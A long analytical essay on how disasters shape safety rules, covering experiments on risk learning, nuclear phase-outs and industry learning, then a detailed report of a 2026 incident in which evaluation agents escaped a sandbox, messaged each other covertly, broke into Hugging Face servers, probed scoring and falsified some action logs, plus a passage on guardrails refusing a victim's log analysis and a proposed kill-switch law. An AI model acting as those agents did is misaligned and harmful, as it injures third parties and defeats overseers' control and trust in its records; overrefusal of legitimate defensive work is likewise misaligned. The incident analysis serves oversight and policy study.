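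Giving a struggling division more money can be sensible, so the funding alone doesn't show poor judgment. But both groups had the same news, so the difference between them came from personal responsibility. If officials behave similarly, the people who wrote a safety rule are poor judges of whether to keep it. However, the students had no career or reputation at stake, and someone who has run a programme for years may know good reasons to persist that a newcomer doesn't.

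People can also hold on to a mistaken belief by avoiding too much. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, asked 101 online participants to play beekeepers. Each hive contained one of 16 kinds of cartoon bee, which differed in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. Harvesting honey from friendly bees earned 2 cents, and a sting cost 10. A quarter of the kinds were dangerous, and all of these had the same two features, such as six legs and a striped body. One group learned about a hive only by harvesting from it, while the other was also told what would have happened at the hives it avoided.

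In a later test, the first group chose correctly 71.5 per cent of the time and the second 81.5 per cent. Participants in the first group were more likely to follow a rule based on one feature, such as avoiding every striped bee. A beekeeper who follows that rule is never stung, but also avoids a third of the friendly kinds and so never learns that they are friendly.

This resembles many safety rules more closely than the simple hot stove model does. The beekeepers correctly learn that some hives are dangerous, but they define the danger too broadly. An agency could make the same mistake by banning a whole class of machines after an accident that only happened because a particular design was used in a particular way. The cost in the experiment was modest, however. The two groups' average earnings didn't differ significantly, partly because a few people in the better-informed group harvested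 from nearly every hive and often got stung.

Rich and Gureckis note that researchers have had surprising difficulty producing the basic hot stove effect, with a single risky option, in the laboratory. One reason may be that people also rely on small samples, which can push them toward the risky option. Fujikawa had 42 Japanese students choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points 80 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.2. If the hot stove effect holds, a few zeros should drive people away from the risky button. But most short runs contain few zeros or none, so someone who relies on a handful of results should prefer the risky button.

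The students chose the risky button 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. Fujikawa concludes that the two tendencies roughly cancelled each other out. Individual students varied widely, with eight choosing the risky button no more than 14 times in 400 and five choosing it more than 360 times. Some of the eight may have preferred a certain payoff, so it is hard to tell how many had fallen into a trap.

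### Near misses and rare events

When bad outcomes are rare, people who rely on small samples become complacent. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned about it by sampling its results. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely. *Context-dependent outcome expectation contributes to experience-based risky choice* lists small samples as one proposed cause of this gap, along with differences in how people weigh probabilities.

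The gap may help explain why operators and the public disagree after an accident. An engineer who has run a chemical plant for fifteen years without an explosion knows the danger from experience and may give it too little weight, while a neighbour who has read about an explosion at a similar plant knows it from description and may give it too much. This can happen even if both are honest and attentive.

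Laboratory studies by Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people can fail to learn from a near miss, even though it reveals a danger without causing the harm. People rated a manager whose project had narrowly escaped failure about as well as one whose project had succeeded, and they rated both more highly than one whose project had failed. In another study, people who had information about earlier near misses were more likely to choose a risky option than people without it. They seem to have taken the near misses as a sign that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

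That inference is sometimes right. If a safety valve opened and stopped an explosion, the engineer has some reason to trust the valve. If only the wind direction prevented the explosion, the near miss is a reason to worry. The Eastland's near-capsize in 1904 was a near miss of this second kind.

### When to expect overreaction or complacency

People are most likely to overreact to a danger when they know it mainly through a vivid account of one disaster and think about how bad it was without comparing its probability with anything else. A legislature that meets a month after a disaster is in this situation. People who have often done something without harm, like those at a company with a long clean record, are more likely to be complacent, especially if luck has protected them.

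When a rule has been in force for years without a disaster, people who have to follow it may decide that the danger was exaggerated and press for the rule to be removed. Its enforcers may instead take those years as proof that it works, as the Forest Service could in the 1950s. Outcome bias makes both mistakes easier, because it lets each group reach its conclusion without asking what would have happened under a different rule.

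Using these experiments to predict what agencies and legislatures will do involves a lot of guesswork. Most participants were students or online volunteers who made decisions alone, for a few cents or for nothing. Fischhoff's students spent 20 to 30 minutes on a questionnaire, whereas the Forest Service kept its 10 a.m. rule for 43 years. None of the experiments concerned an AI accident. An agency also has statisticians who can look up how many people die of asthma, and procedures that may catch one person's error. But its leaders answer to politicians and voters, who may share the same biases and have less information.

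Outcome bias seems the most likely of these findings to matter in government, because it held up in a large replication and can influence officials who don't share it. An official who knows that a good decision can end badly must still expect others to judge it by the result. This probably helps explain why many fire managers are reluctant to let a fire burn even where policy allows it.

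## Statistical studies of what follows disasters

Researchers study what governments and companies do after real disasters by counting hearings, reactors, crashes and deaths, and trying to estimate what those counts would have been without the disaster.

### Whether disasters change policy

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, is the fullest comparison of focusing events and covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Large disasters usually brought news coverage and congressional hearings, but further action depended heavily on who was ready to use the attention. Engineers and seismologists came to hearings on earthquakes with proposals for preventing damage. No comparable group of advocates worked on hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

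John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon concluded that officials rarely design a solution after a problem catches their attention. Specialists have usually been promoting their proposals for years, and when an opportunity comes, they present one as the solution to a current problem. These opportunities are brief, so the proposal has to be ready beforehand. For example, Congress had been arguing about an oil pollution law since the 1970s, and the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 led it to pass one within 17 months.

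If Kingdon is right, the rule that follows a disaster depends as much on which proposals were ready as on what went wrong. This can help, since a proposal that specialists have debated for ten years is probably better than one a committee writes in a month. But the specialists may have designed it for a different problem, as Kefauver did with the drug proposals he made before thalidomide.

Sometimes a proposal fails even when it is ready and has wide public attention. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the number needed. In other cases people lose interest. *After the Storm Has Passed* (Lee, Lampel and Shapira, 2020), a review of research on how organisations learn from crises, quotes the virologist David Ho on the SARS epidemic, which ended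 in July 2003. He said that by the next year there was hardly any interest and research funding dried up. But Taiwan and South Korea, which had lived through SARS and a later outbreak of a related disease, MERS, were among the best prepared when Covid-19 arrived.

A country can also learn one lesson at the expense of another. The Scholars Strategy Network page *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises a 2008 article he co-wrote on why the government failed after Hurricane Katrina. The article attributes the failure partly to the division of powers between Washington and the states, but more to the national focus on "homeland security" after September 2001, which drew attention away from natural hazards and eroded the government's ability to deal with them. Birkland (2009) accepts that attention to terrorism may have been too low before the attacks. The country may therefore have been right to shift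 its focus towards terrorism but shifted it too far.

In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland also describes dangers that specialists know well but the public does not, such as earthquakes near Memphis. He explains policy improvement through experience that builds up over several disasters. His explanation fits California, which has frequent earthquakes, much better than a place that has one every few centuries.

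### Where the 72 and 90 per cent figures come from

Nuclear power is the best-measured case of a retreat from a technology after accidents, and people who warn of an AI backlash often cite it. Just Security says that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident was associated with a 72 per cent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and that countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl in 1986.

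The figures probably come from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. In a Slate article after the 2011 Fukushima accident, he described a data set covering nearly 75 accidents and every nuclear power plant built between 1965 and 2000. In *Splitting Atoms* (2011), he used data on 123 countries over the same years and concluded that major accidents make countries substantially less likely to build plants, especially democracies and countries with no nuclear industry yet.

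His logit model estimates the chance that a country starts building reactors, given its wealth, its energy supply and whether a major accident has occurred. The 72 per cent fall is in that chance, not in the number of reactors. If a country had a 10 per cent chance of starting construction in a given year, the accident would reduce it to about 3 per cent. A country that went from starting six reactors a year to one would show no change, because it is still building.

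In *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, Csereklyei (2013) reached a different conclusion about Three Mile Island. She looked at the capacity of reactors under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. Chernobyl had a significant negative effect worldwide, but Three Mile Island's effect was limited to the United States. Even Chernobyl's effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years.

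The two studies use different countries, years and measures, so they could both be correct. But both rely on few accidents. Csereklyei's study has about 1,400 observations, one for each country in each year, but only three accidents, one of them at a small Swiss research reactor at Lucens. Every country experienced Chernobyl in the same year, so if anything else discouraged reactor building around the world in the late 1980s, such as cheap oil and gas, its effect will be hard to separate statistically from the accident's.

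### What else stopped reactor construction

American nuclear power was in trouble before the accident at Three Mile Island. American reactor orders fell from 41 in 1973 to none in 1978, according to the energy analyst Amory Lovins, whom Green quotes in *Did Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima kill nuclear power?*, published by an anti-nuclear group. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) calculates that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

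Csereklyei describes several causes of the decline in nuclear construction. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, which left utilities with more capacity than they needed. Inflation and high interest rates hurt nuclear plants more than most, because nearly all the cost comes before a plant sells any power. Separate federal and state reviews lengthened construction. Worldwide, construction starts were already falling significantly from 1977.

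Still, sixty per cent of the cancellations came after the accident, and utilities started no new reactors for about thirty years. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...?*, an article on Koomey's website, describes the common view that safety rules adopted after the accident, and the lawsuits around them, made reactors too slow and expensive to compete. Those rules could have ended projects that might otherwise have recovered when interest rates fell. The economic explanation isn't conclusive either, since Csereklyei's own regressions showed no significant effect of interest rates, inflation or national income on construction. The accident probably deepened and prolonged an American decline that had other causes.

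Governments also announced policies that they did not carry out. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum and then decided to give up nuclear power by 2010. Daniel Nohrstedt, whose research Csereklyei summarises, concludes that there would have been no referendum without the accident, but that short-term party interests drove it. The government then allowed new plants to load fuel and companies to build more. When Chernobyl spread fallout over Sweden, the governing coalition did not speed up the phase-out, despite immense public pressure. Later governments did not keep the promise to give up nuclear power by 2010, so it would be a mistake to count the Swedish decision as a locked-in rule.

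### The harm from retreating from nuclear power

The clearest measurement of harm comes from Germany. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha studied the closure of more than half of the country's nuclear capacity after Fukushima. They used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In their estimate, the social cost was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by local air pollution. An earlier draft estimated about $12 billion and 1,100 deaths a year, so the total is sensitive to the method and to the monetary value economists assign to a life.

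The benefit of closing the reactors is a lower risk of a nuclear accident. Suppose a severe accident would cost €500 billion and Germany closed ten reactors. The closures would justify a cost of €3 billion a year only if each reactor had at least a 1 in 1,700 chance of such an accident every year. Csereklyei gives calculated risks of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Judging by real accidents, such calculations can be too optimistic, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of about 60 or more to justify that cost. A defender of the phase-out could reply that it built political support for wind and solar power, a benefit that a comparison of power plants would leave out. That is possible, though Germany could also have expanded renewables and closed its coal plants first.

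Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima and burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices. Prices rose most in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, and *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used this difference to study the effects of higher prices. It found that where prices rose, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 per cent of the population. That slightly exceeds an earlier estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant. AEI's *Can the Global Nuclear Renaissance Survive a Big Accident?* mentions only one death linked to the accident's radiation, that of a worker with lung cancer in 2018.

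The comparison with the accident doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing reactors in 2012 could not save anyone from an accident in 2011. The relevant comparison is with any deaths from further accidents that the shutdown prevented, which nobody can observe. Japan had also just learned that its regulators had underestimated tsunamis, so it had good reason to check every reactor. A pause of some months for inspections would have been much easier to defend than one that lasted years. The effect of prices is also harder to isolate because the Japanese public was under pressure to save electricity for other reasons.

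The largest estimate of harm is also the least secure. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper, estimate that the slowdown in reactor building after Chernobyl cost 318 million years of life through air pollution. Their calculation has two main parts:

1. After Chernobyl, the average annual growth in operating reactors fell by 0.301 per country. Across 34 countries and 38 years, that makes 0.301 × 34 × 38, or about 389 missing reactors.
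2. Satellite data for 2001 to 2020 show that the air in the nearest city becomes cleaner after a nuclear plant opens. From this and the link between pollution and life expectancy, they estimate that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life.

Multiplying the two gives roughly the published total. But the count of 389 is right only if Chernobyl caused the whole slowdown. Reactors take many years to build, so a US reactor opening in 1988 would have been ordered in the 1970s, and American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by 1978. The sharp break that Makarin and colleagues find in 1986 must be partly the result of decisions utilities made before the accident.

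The units also differ, because the missing reactors are counted individually while the pollution estimate is for the opening of a whole plant, which often contains several reactors. France has 57 reactors at 19 plants, according to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026). Multiplying the benefit per plant by the number of missing reactors could therefore overstate the loss by a factor of two or three. Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take the figure literally, and say they cannot judge whether the slowdown was harmful overall because they cannot measure the meltdowns it may have prevented.

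Even a tenth of the estimated loss, about 32 million years of life, would be enormous. The study's other results are more solid. Democracies that stopped building reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement. The average age of their reactors rose by nearly four years relative to other countries, and older reactors have more incidents. Fear of accidents may therefore have left people with the more dangerous designs.

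They also found that some of the opposition came from competitors. In the United States, donations from fossil-fuel companies were correlated with anti-nuclear votes in Congress only after Chernobyl. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions made many more speeches against nuclear power after the accident, but didn't speak more about hospitals or clean water. The coal industry had been fighting nuclear power since the 1950s, and the accident gave it a better argument. This fits Kingdon's account, and it means that competitors' interests, rather than lessons about safety, drove some of the retreat from nuclear power.

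### German and Japanese policy in 2026

Germany still bans nuclear power. A centre-left government agreed on a phase-out in 2000. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but returned to the earlier policy of a phase-out after the Fukushima accident a few months later. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in January 2026 that leaving nuclear power had been a serious strategic mistake, but his government hasn't reopened the plants. Workers have been dismantling them, and the staff and suppliers have gone, so switching back now costs far more than it would have in 2012. This is the rising switching cost that Arthur and Pierson describe, and it may now make keeping the ban sensible even if adopting it wasn't.

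Japan kept most of its idle reactors in a condition to restart, and utilities had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. In February 2025 the government dropped its stated aim of reducing dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. In January 2026 TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident. Japan reversed course even though it had suffered the disaster, while Germany, which had no accident, did not. The difference probably has more to do with Japan's need for imported fuel, and with what each country did to its reactors while they were shut, than with fear.

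Other countries' retreat from nuclear power has been uneven. Fortune reports that Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, while Spain still plans to close its seven reactors between 2027 and 2035. Austria and Italy ban nuclear power. Austrian voters rejected their country's only nuclear plant in November 1978, four months before Three Mile Island, so strict rules don't always result from accidents.

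### Road deaths after 11 September 2001

Governments responded to the September 11 attacks with measures such as stronger cockpit doors. Many travellers switched from flying to driving, which is much more dangerous per mile. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years. He estimated that about 350 more people had died on the roads because they avoided flying. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) extended his estimate to a full year and put the number at about 1,500 deaths, roughly six times the number of people killed on board the four hijacked aircraft.

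*Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, and up to 2,300 in total as the effect faded. The monthly figure comes to 981 deaths over three months, nearly three times Gigerenzer's first estimate for the same period.

Most of this difference comes from how the studies estimated the number of people who would have died anyway. Gigerenzer used an average of earlier years as his baseline. The economists used a regression that allowed for long-term trends, weather and other influences on driving. If roads were becoming safer for other reasons, an average of earlier years is too high a baseline and hides some of the extra deaths. But a regression has to assume a particular trend, and with tens of thousands of road deaths a year, a small change in that trend can shift the estimated total by hundreds over many months. The longer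 the period studied, the less certain it is that the attacks caused any given month's excess.

Some researchers doubt that extra driving explains the deaths. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009), Su, Tran and colleagues found that the rise in fatal crashes was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. If they are right, the attacks still led to those deaths, but not through a mistaken choice to avoid flying.

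People also avoided flying partly because of the new rules. In an earlier paper, Blalock and colleagues estimated that screening checked baggage reduced air passengers by about 6 per cent, and that this led to around 129 road deaths in the last three months of 2002. The screening rule is closer to a harmful safety doctrine than the fear of flying is, because the rule remained after the fear had faded. Whether it did net harm depends on how many bombs it kept off aircraft, which no one knows.

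The fear faded, and travellers went back to flying over the next few years because airlines kept operating and anyone could see that flights were landing safely. People had started driving without any institution telling them to, and they could stop without waiting for a rule to change.

### Industries that learned from accidents

Statistics from industries with many accidents are more encouraging. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, mining organisations became less likely to have a disaster after experiencing disasters or minor accidents of their own, and after disasters at other organisations.

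A mine could appear to improve after its own disaster even if it changed nothing, because mines that have just had very bad luck will have better luck on average afterwards. But this can't explain why mines also improved after disasters at other mines. Government inspectors may be part of the reason, since they can apply a lesson from one mine to all the others.

Airlines show a similar pattern, with one exception. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that American airlines between 1990 and 2007 improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning, which agrees with the laboratory studies by Dillon and Tinsley. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) found that airlines learned more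 when their previous accidents and incidents had varied causes. Varied accidents may force people to look beyond the simple explanation they would settle on after a run of similar ones.

Baum and Dahlin (2007), covered in the same review by Lee and colleagues, studied American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. They found that a railway learned more from other railways when its accident rate was far from its target, and relied more on its own experience when the rate was close to it. This suggests that a company with an ordinary safety record may ignore useful evidence from a competitor's disaster.

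After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share such evidence. It sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each plant, and the plant's chief executive hears the grade in front of other chief executives. A poor grade can also raise the plant's insurance costs. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that competing companies agreed to this because they believed another serious accident anywhere would endanger them all. Each therefore had a reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country.

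American reactors went from running at under 60 per cent of capacity around 1980 to about 90 per cent by the early 2000s, and had far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to say how much of this improvement the institute caused, because the federal regulator tightened its own rules at the same time. Makarin and colleagues also cite research showing that the deregulation of electricity markets in the late 1990s made reactors more efficient without any detectable loss of safety. Still, the accident that discouraged new reactors also seems to have helped make existing ones safer.

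### Learning and then forgetting

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue that organisations focus more on safety and less on their other goals after a serious error. As time passes without another one, they shift their focus back to goals such as innovation and forget some of what they learned, until the next serious error. NASA, for example, reorganised its safety work after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the board that investigated the 2003 loss of Columbia found many of the same failings.

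This is the opposite of lock-in, and it can happen without any change to the formal rules. An agency may keep a safety office and its paperwork for decades while managers stop listening to the office's staff. Researchers who measure only whether a rule is still in force would record this as persistence.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organisations launching rockets learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge from failures faded more slowly. A failed launch is hard to overlook and usually leads to a detailed investigation, which may help people remember it.

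A company can also learn from each accident but miss what the accidents have in common. Lee and colleagues give the example of BP. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, a pipeline in Alaska leaked for five days in 2006, and the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in 2010. BP improved safety in refining after the first accident and in pipelines after the second. These lessons were correct for those divisions but of little use to the next division that had an accident. Lee and colleagues argue that BP didn't recognise a deeper problem, a culture that put profit ahead of safety.

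### How common mistaken lessons are

None of these studies estimates what share of disasters leave behind a mistaken rule. Madsen's coal study comes closest to a fair sample, because it covers a whole industry, including the accidents that nobody remembers. But it measures whether accidents became rarer, which isn't enough to show that the lessons were right. Accidents also become rarer when a mine closes or an airline cancels half its flights. To find rules that are too strict, researchers would also need to measure what the rules cost, as Jarvis and colleagues did for Germany.

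Most studies that measure the harm done by a retreat after a disaster start from famous events, so they have the selection problem that Geddes described. They show that this harm can be greater than one would expect from the number of direct victims, but not that it usually is.

Coal mines and airlines had enough accidents and incidents to compare, and usually some operators were still doing things slightly differently. Nuclear power had three famous accidents in more than thirty years, involving very different reactors, and countries drew broad conclusions from each. If this pattern is general, mistaken lessons should be more frequent after rare, frightening accidents than after common ones. It is also hardest to tell from statistics whether a lesson drawn from such a rare accident was mistaken.

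## The AI incidents of 2026 and the lessons drawn from them

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody died, and the damage was slight compared with a shipwreck or a great fire. But both companies and a team of outside investigators have published detailed accounts, so we can compare what happened with the conclusions people drew from it, often within a day or two.

### The breach

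OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In it, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a string of characters, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agents could reach one internal service, which supplied approved software.

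According to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) tested its models without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, and used versions that refused fewer such requests, to find out the most the models could do. The agents also ran without the instructions and automatic reviews that restrain the versions customers use. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said the company did not monitor its evaluation system by default.

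Most of the agents responsible ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release on 9 July. From 8 July, agents used previously unknown flaws in the software service to reach the internet. They also found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the live systems that run Hugging Face's website, using other flaws and login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and copied some internal data and four private collections of code.

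OpenAI first said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded instead that they did it mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The investigation examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions. It found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected the scoring program to check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

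Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The test's designers had not meant to include impossible tasks, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a given flaw can be exploited.

The outside investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they say these agents are often unreliable. Their counts are therefore approximate, although OpenAI's report supports the main findings.

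### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI's technical report gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Security staff trace suspicious activity to the hacking test and advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has taken administrator control of the software service, and take it offline |
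| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The 27 June advice may look worse in hindsight than it did then. A clearer failure is that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand that agents were communicating, even though one OpenAI team had seen both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

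The July outage was a near miss of the kind that Dillon and Tinsley studied. Staff treated it as a software fault with a known fix, which was correct but incomplete. They closed the route they had found, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but agents found another route the next day.

Hugging Face told the public and the police about the attack before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI made its own disclosure five days later, though no law required it to.

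### Whether the models or the company failed

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. He told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that the breach was clear evidence that society doesn't know how to build powerful agents fully safely. No human had directed or intended the attack, and it had done real harm. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, renewed its call for an international ban.

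Some of the evidence published in August supports this view. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then gave the goal of finding a solution as a reason to continue. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the records investigators checked. OpenAI also found that agents probed the limits of their environment more often as one of the research model's training runs went on, and that this behaviour sometimes earned a reward in that run. Turning off the guardrails can't be the whole explanation, because the model had already learned some of these habits.

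However, "out of control" can mean two things. Nobody at OpenAI wanted or directed the attack, so the company had lost control in the ordinary sense. But as Fortune (2026) pointed out, the models were trying to score well on a test OpenAI had given them, not pursuing a goal of their own choosing. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives but less so about the danger, since the victim was attacked either way.

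Security specialists were more inclined to blame the company. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off" (quoted by the legal scholar Kate Klonick in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, 2026). Jake Williams of the security advisory firm IANS Research strongly suspected a control failure in OpenAI's testing. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer who has audited systems used in nuclear plants, told Booth that an environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet.

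OpenAI's later experiments partly support the specialists. The company measured how often models attacked the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it restored the instructions and software it uses in public products. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safe. But the findings suggest that the company left out tools it already had that could have prevented much of the harm.

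These two explanations are compatible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, describes the breach as a colossal failure of supervision on top of the failures of the model and the infrastructure. Better containment would probably have stopped these agents. It is harder to say whether it would stop much more capable ones, since these agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers knew about. If better containment would not stop them, a company that fixed only its sandbox would be safe for a year or two and then have the same problem again.

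### Guardrails that hindered the victim

Hugging Face also reported that the guardrails on leading commercial models had hindered its investigation. Its staff first tried these models when they needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attackers had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

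The attacking models ran with weakened guardrails, while the defenders had to use models with full guardrails. The programmer Willison (2026) called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models without restrictions.

Policy experts disagreed about what should follow. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted American policy to support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models, and argued that governments would then have a duty to defend the organisations that could no longer use those models to defend themselves.

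The incident is weaker evidence for removing guardrails than it first appears. Hugging Face still finished its analysis, and it had another good reason to run a model on its own machines, because this kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. It said explicitly that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Providers can also vet defenders in advance and give them fuller access, while keeping the guardrails in place for everyone else. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme within days.

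### Klonick's argument and the replies to it

Eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, Klonick argued that treating the breach as a story about an overpowering machine would lead Congress to the wrong law. In her view, OpenAI had described its own control failure in a way that advertised its models. She used historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's most grandiose claims. Lawmakers who accept those claims, she argued, will look for a way to switch the machine off, but a switch does nothing about a company that disables its safeguards and harms a third party, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. She preferred mandatory incident reports, independent containment audits, security standards for internal tests, and liability rules.

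She also worries that Congress will find it hard to change course later. Her example is website cookie notices, which have survived although they are widely thought ineffective, because it is harder to build agreement on replacing a rule than on writing a first one. She applied this lock-in argument to AI before any law existed.

Klonick accepts that safety researchers can claim some vindication, since a company did lose control of an agent that then attacked a real victim. Mowshowitz thinks both the model and the supervision failed. If so, Congress has reason to regulate both, and a shutdown requirement is a mistake only if it replaces better rules.

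The August reports also complicate her claim that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". She was right about a good deal, since OpenAI had left its agents a connection to a shared service and missed several warnings. But the agents had to find and exploit unknown flaws to get any further. A rule based only on her explanation might require companies to check their settings but not what their training rewards.

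The cost of switching is harder to judge. Cookie notices are one example, and officials changed some of the rules described earlier in this history within months. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, so a legal duty to keep that ability would require little new investment. Costs like those of the houses built near American forests would accumulate slowly, if at all. The more likely harm is that Congress passes a shutdown law, considers the problem solved and moves on.

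### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The bill Klonick had in mind is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a statement that day, Lieu warned that powerful AI systems "can go rogue", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

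Yet the breach probably did not inspire the text. The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July. On that day the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems, and neither company had told the public anything. The sponsors already had a proposal when the news gave them an opportunity, as Kingdon's account of policymaking would predict. OpenAI's description of the breach therefore can't have given them the idea of a kill switch, though it may have helped them win support for it.

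The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

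Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down entirely. The department could order a company to take any of these steps if it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, but it would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would check.

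| Step or penalty | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|
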